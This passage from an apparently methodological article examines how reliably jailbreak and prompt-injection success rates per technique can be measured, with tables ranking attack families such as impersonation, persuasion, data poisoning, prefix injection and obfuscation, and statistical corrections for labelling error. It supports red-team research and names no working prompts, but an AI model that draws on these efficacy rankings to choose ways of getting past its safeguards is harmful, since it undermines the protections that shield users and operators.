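| Data poisoning | 34 of 198 | 17.2% | 13–23% | 4 | 16.9% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 105 of 696 | 15.1% | 13–18% | 2 | 14.3% |
| Persuasion | 36 of 250 | 14.4% | 11–19% | 2 | 17.1% |
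| Cognitive overload | 38 of 289 | 13.1% | 10–18% | 3 | 13.7% |
| Goal conflict | 74 of 624 | 11.9% | 10–15% | 1 | 13.2% |
| Privilege escalation | 11 of 100 | 11.0% | 6–19% | 2 | 12.5% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 13 of 139 | 9.4% | 6–15% | 2 | 7.8% |
| No technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% | 3–13% | – | 6.1% |

The successes in the table add up to 330, although only 185 conversations succeeded. Prompts based on the "Do Anything Now" persona, for example, combine fiction with goal conflict, so each of their seven successes counts in at least two rows.

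### Which rankings would survive

The intervals for the seven families all overlap, so chance alone could explain their order. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the method assumes independent conversations, whereas the students produced about 28 each on average and some conversations are branches that share an opening. Intervals are much wider in smaller datasets. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in hacking contests, reports a 66.7% success rate for one technique from three attempts, with an interval from 20.8% to 93.9%.

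Modest label error could also change the order of the rows. Relabelling at most four of the 185 successful conversations would swap any two neighbouring rows. This is a worst case, since real errors would go in both directions and partly cancel out. But the families overlap enough to make such errors easy. A student's claim to have switched on an administrator mode could count as privilege escalation, and citing an official body could count as persuasion, but an annotator might choose either label for an invented order from a system administrator.

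*Guarding the Guardrails* provides a real example of an unstable ranking. Persuasion ranks fourth in the paper but second on its project page, where the table covers 1,398 conversations, 34 more than the paper, and 195 successes. The extra conversations can't explain all the changes. Impersonation's success rate is 14.3% on the project page, but adding all 24 extra failures and none of the extra successes to that family would have lowered its rate only to 14.6%. Someone must also have changed some labels or verdicts, or removed some conversations.

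Small families are especially vulnerable to wrongly added labels. If annotators gave "privilege escalation" to 5% of the conversations that lacked it, about two thirds of that family's 100 labels would be wrong. The same error rate would make only about 5% of the impersonation labels wrong. At a 1% error rate, about 13% of the privilege escalation labels would still be wrong.

The boundary between the automatic category, at the top of the table, and the encoding family, at the bottom, is uncertain. The encoding family includes "lexical techniques", short triggers that attackers may find by algorithm, and the automatic category also covers such triggers. The 41 conversations labelled only with lexical techniques account for 12 of the encoding family's 13 successes. Without them, the family's rate would be 1 in 98. If annotators had instead put all the automatic attacks in the encoding family,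 its rate would be about 13%, provided that no conversation already had both labels. Encoding could therefore rank last or near the middle, depending on how the labelling rules treat a trigger's origin.

Data poisoning ranks high because of a similarly small group, "incremental poisoning", in which the attacker works towards the harmful request over several turns. Used alone, this technique succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations. The family's other 162 conversations succeeded 13.6% of the time, the same as the average for the whole challenge. Several turns may also give an attacker more chances, but this probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because successful conversations in the challenge were only slightly longer than average, at 3.02 messages against 2.85. Extra chances can matter more over many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success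 per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

The results for combined techniques are also unclear, and give no sign that adding objective juxtaposition to prefix injection helped. Prefix injection dictates how the reply must begin, and objective juxtaposition pairs a legitimate goal with a harmful one. The researchers call them the most effective pair, with 6 successes in 20 conversations, or 30%. But prefix injection succeeded in 19 of about 61 combined attacks overall, which leaves 13 successes in about 41 attacks, or 32%, without objective juxtaposition.

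The difference least sensitive to labelling errors is between automatic attacks, which succeeded 23.5% of the time, and conversations with no technique, which succeeded 6.4% of the time. It would remain statistically significant at the 5% level if two of the automatic successes were relabelled "no technique", but not if three were. The researchers also conclude that using a technique raises the success rate considerably. Conversations with any technique succeeded 14.2% of the time, against 6.4% for those without, but this difference would no longer be significant if two successes were relabelled "no technique". The data don't support a firm ranking of the seven families.

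## Correcting the statistics and improving the labels

Researchers who know how often their annotators make each kind of mistake can correct a success rate without relabelling every prompt. They usually estimate those error rates from a small sample that people have labelled carefully, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the correction. Researchers can also reduce the number of errors by changing how they label prompts.

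### Working back from known error rates

In the example of 1,000 prompts, annotators recognized 85% of the prompts that used technique A (their sensitivity) and correctly withheld the label from 90% of the others (their specificity). They labelled 25% of the prompts A, although the true share was 20%. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true share:

estimated share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

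(0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20

If no prompts used A, these annotators would still give 10% of prompts the label, so the numerator subtracts that 10%. The denominator is 0.75 because prompts that use A are 75 percentage points more likely to get the label than prompts that don't (85% versus 10%).

The same formula corrects the success rate. Of the 200 successful prompts, 110 (55%) had the A label, and (0.55 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.75 is 0.60. Technique A therefore accounts for 60% of the successes, or 120. An estimated 200 prompts used A, so its success rate is 60%, which matches the true rate. The other 80 successes came from the 800 prompts that used B, so its rate is 10%, which also matches.

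*Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* (De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues, 2018) derives an equivalent correction for vaccine studies in which vaccination records may be wrong. In its simulations, recording unvaccinated people as vaccinated caused the most bias when 10% of people were vaccinated, and recording vaccinated people as unvaccinated caused the most when 95% were. By the same logic, missed labels matter most for a technique that nearly every prompt uses, because the mislabeled prompts are mixed in with the few that don't use it.

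### When the error rates are slightly wrong

Researchers rarely know specificity exactly. The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong value in the original example and in the version where only 20 of the 1,000 prompts use technique A.

| Assumed specificity | Common technique: share | Common technique: success rate | Rare technique: share | Rare technique: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
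| 88% | 17.8% | 66% | Below zero | Impossible |
| 90% (correct) | 20% | 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 92% | 22.1% | 55% | 4.5% | 32% |

An error of two percentage points hardly matters for the common technique, but for the rare one it more than doubles the estimated share and nearly halves the success rate. To measure a specificity of 90% to within two points either way, researchers would need about 860 correctly labelled prompts that don't use the technique.

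An early survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County had the same problem. Under one set of assumptions, *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) estimates that 0.4% to 1.8% of people had been infected, but the statistics alone do not rule out zero. Lowering the assumed false positive rate by one percentage point raised the estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

The formula can also produce impossible results. With the MLCommons judge's published error rates, it would give the benchmark an unsafe rate under attack of about −42%. Some researchers set negative estimates to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but a negative result may mean that the error rates come from different material than the data being corrected.

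Researchers can avoid negative numbers by checking a sample of prompts with each label. In the original example, 170 of the 250 prompts labelled A and 30 of the 750 labelled B really use A, which gives the correct total of 200. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* used this approach in a survey where 2.2% of people called themselves vegetarian. About two thirds of them reported eating meat, poultry or fish, even though the label's specificity was 98%. The share of labels that are right depends on how common the technique is, so researchers have to repeat this check for each dataset.

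Statistical correction can't recover a technique that annotators never record. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged nothing in one batch, so the correction had no flags to work from. It also warns that error rates must be measured at the same level of detail as the shares they correct. For example, error rates for PIAtlas's six classes can't correct the shares of its 34 techniques.

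### Errors that depend on success or on the dataset

The correction can increase the error if annotators mislabel successful and failed prompts at different rates. In the earlier example of annotators who could see the model's responses, both techniques truly succeeded 20% of the time, but the observed rates were 29% for A and 17% for B. Applying the annotators' overall specificity of 90% to the successes gives corrected rates of 33% and 17%, so the false gap grows from 12 points to 17.

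This happens because the annotators wrongly gave the A label to 25% of the successful B prompts, not 10%. With separate error rates for successes and failures, the formula returns the correct 20% for both techniques. Researchers therefore need enough carefully labelled examples of each outcome.

Using error rates from another dataset is also risky. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen formula for models that judge other models' answers, partly because it still works if the share of correct answers changes. But the formula works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

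Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can change a great deal between models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's. The correction formula divides by that sum minus one, here only 0.38 or 0.09, which magnifies any error in the rates. In Fiedler's biology tests, using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. The same could happen if researchers measured an annotator's errors on simple benchmark injections and used them to correct labels for attacks from a competition.

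### Adjusting many cheap labels with a few careful ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. A model labels every prompt, a person labels a random sample, and researchers use the differences within the sample to adjust the model's overall figure:

corrected share = model's share for all prompts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

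Each label counts as 1 if the technique is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the model makes the same errors as the annotators in the original example, and an expert labels 100 prompts from a large collection with the same mix. On average, the expert adds three A labels that the model missed and removes eight wrong ones, which lowers the share of prompts labeled A by 5 percentage points, from the model's 25% to a corrected 20%.

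*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased. The method's original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), reports that treating a model's predictions as correct gave a range that missed the true value in every application tested.

The gain in precision can be small. In the example, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 8 points for the expert's 100 labels alone. For the rare technique, the basic method is less precise than using the expert's labels alone, with a margin of 6 points instead of 3, because the model's many false labels add noise.

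*PPI++* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement that relies less on the model when its labels are less useful. But *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone if the sample is small and the model's labels are only weakly related to the human ones.

Damianakis and Psounis used prediction-powered inference to correct PIAtlas's class shares. The first author had labelled 300 templates, 174 from benchmarks and 126 from the LLMail-Inject competition. They had oversampled the less common classes, so they weighted each template by its chance of selection.

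| Class | LLMail-Inject: Claude | LLMail-Inject: corrected (95% interval) | Benchmarks: Claude | Benchmarks: corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 98.5% | 99.3% (97.3–100) | 99.2% | 99.2% (97.8–100) |
| Structural Spoofing | 75.6% | 75.6% (73.9–77.4) | 35.3% | 33.8% (30.9–36.2) |
| Obfuscation | 68.7% | 63.2% (57.9–67.7) | 5.4% | 4.6% (2.1–6.6) |
| Social Engineering | 66.6% | 59.3% (53.9–64.0) | 29.5% | 27.5% (24.6–29.6) |
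| Scenario Framing | 4.3% | 5.3% (3.2–8.1) | 13.6% | 13.1% (11.2–14.7) |
| Output Coercion | 11.8% | 12.6% (8.8–16.6) | 8.4% | 7.9% (6.1–9.5) |

The correction changed the competition figures for Social Engineering and Obfuscation the most. Competitors still used Structural Spoofing, Obfuscation and Social Engineering much more often than benchmark designers did, and Scenario Framing less often. The gap for Social Engineering fell from 37 points to 32. Proportionally, the correction had a larger effect on the share of competition templates with only one class, which rose from 4.0% to 7.5%.

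The corrected 59.3% is an estimate of the share the first author would have found by labelling all 4,000 competition templates. If the author tended to overlook brief claims of authority that Claude noticed, the correction moved a good estimate away from the truth. The interval doesn't cover this risk, since it accounts only for the choice of templates in the sample. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes a method that accounts for human mistakes, but the method needs more than one human label per item.

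More annotators can't help if the text lacks the information the definition requires. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that these corrections assume an expert can read a text and give its true label. For example, nobody can tell whether an injection is "on-topic" without knowing the user's task.

Damianakis and Psounis suggest that other researchers can use their labelled sample to correct further statistics about each class. Success rates would be hard to correct this way. Only 1.4% of the competition's distinct submissions achieved their goal, so the 126 competition templates probably include very few successes.

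### Several annotators and no reference labels

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate annotators' error rates when nobody knows the correct labels. Researchers can carry it out in four steps:

1. Give each prompt the label that most annotators chose.
2. Treat those labels as correct for now, and calculate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every prompt.
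4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

This method can improve on a majority vote if annotators make different mistakes. For example, if one annotator often labels a human's claim to a role as "persona", the method can learn to give that annotator's "persona" labels less weight.

With one yes-or-no technique, the method generally needs at least three annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns: the technique's true share and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Three annotators provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had only two model annotators, used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

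Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators have the error rates from the original example, where 20% of prompts use technique A. Two label a prompt A and the third labels it B. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the prompt uses A is 75%. If the second annotator copied the first, only two of the labels are independent, and the probability is 26%.

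Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each question, the reference was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

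9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the questions, slightly less than the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

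Asking one model several times is an even weaker substitute for separate annotators. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers from the same model in every setting it examined. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), researchers who don't assume independence can generally calculate only a range of possible values.

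### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often labelling errors change a study's conclusions in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Most were about differences between groups, similar to asking whether one jailbreak technique works better than another.

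Even with the best models tested, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels for about 31% of hypotheses, and with the smallest models it differed for half. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than created a false one. Errors were most common near the threshold for statistical significance, where nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong. Many comparisons between jailbreak techniques are also close, including those between the seven families in the Sapienza challenge.

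Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how much human annotators agreed on a task and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from a model's labels. Changes to the prompt's wording explained less than 1% of the variation in that risk. But someone who tried several models and wordings and kept the most convenient result could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed.

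With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought the rate down to the intended level, but the share of real differences that researchers missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. A team that corrects its success rates may therefore no longer be able to tell which technique works better.

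The study is from September 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors. The choice of model may still matter, because different models make different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that these differences, even among leading models, can change the results of later analyses.

### Labelling changes with measured benefits

Evidence from other fields supports two changes. The first is to have a second person label the same prompts independently. In the propaganda study by Da San Martino and colleagues, a second annotator caught many passages that the first had missed.

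The second reader could label just part of the data. In the Sapienza challenge, for example, they could reread all 185 successful conversations and a random sample of the 1,179 failures. This would focus the work on the conversations that affect the rates most and show whether annotators had treated successes differently from failures.

The second change is to hide the model's response from annotators. Holman and colleagues' comparison of blinded and unblinded experiments suggests that this would help. Interviewers who know a person's exposure may also question them differently without meaning to, according to *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a review of research on pesticides and health. Nobody has measured how hiding responses affects jailbreak labels.

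Evidence from prompt injections also supports reporting results for broad categories. Claude and the first author agreed more closely on PIAtlas's classes than on its techniques, even after correction for chance. Researchers can still publish a technique's rate when agreement on that technique is high enough.

### Reasonable practice without a direct test

Damianakis and Psounis asked Claude to quote the words behind every label, and over 99.5% of the quotations appeared word for word in the template. So Claude seldom invented its evidence, but it could still misread a real quotation. The first author rejected 12 of Claude's 110 Obfuscation labels, even though each had a quotation. Quotations make such disputes easier to settle because a reader can go straight to the relevant words, but they don't help anyone find a missing label.

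Boundary rules are also promising, since Claude and the first author seldom confused neighbouring classes. But the study had no comparison group without the rules, and the first author had helped write them. A better test would give the same prompts to two groups of newcomers and the rules to only one group.

Researchers could run a similar test on models. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity* compares how much a model's labels change when it receives a different definition and when it receives a rewording of the same one. If rewording a boundary rule changed the labels as much as replacing it, the written rule would not control the model's decisions very well.

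Keeping the maker's record of each prompt's technique beside the label readers inferred lets other people find mismatches like those in the AutoPI test. Researchers can also calculate each technique's success rate twice, once from the records and once from the readers' labels, to see whether the ranking of techniques depends on which source they use.

### Publishing a rate that others can check

A per-technique rate is easier to check if researchers also publish the number of successes and attempts, each annotator's original labels, and the rule for counting prompts with several labels. If they used a human-labeled sample to correct the rate, readers also need to know how they selected the sample. Damianakis and Psounis published their labels, quotations, prompts and sampling weights, so a second annotator could label the same 300 templates and recalculate the class shares.

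Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and its instructions before seeing the results, and reporting every combination tested. This makes it harder to pick a favourable answer, deliberately or by accident.

When the error rates are uncertain, researchers can publish a range instead of a single corrected figure. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* recommends trying a range of plausible values for sensitivity and specificity. For the rare technique in the example, a specificity between 90% and 92% would give a corrected success rate between 32% and 60%. That range does not include the uncertainty from the small number of prompts.
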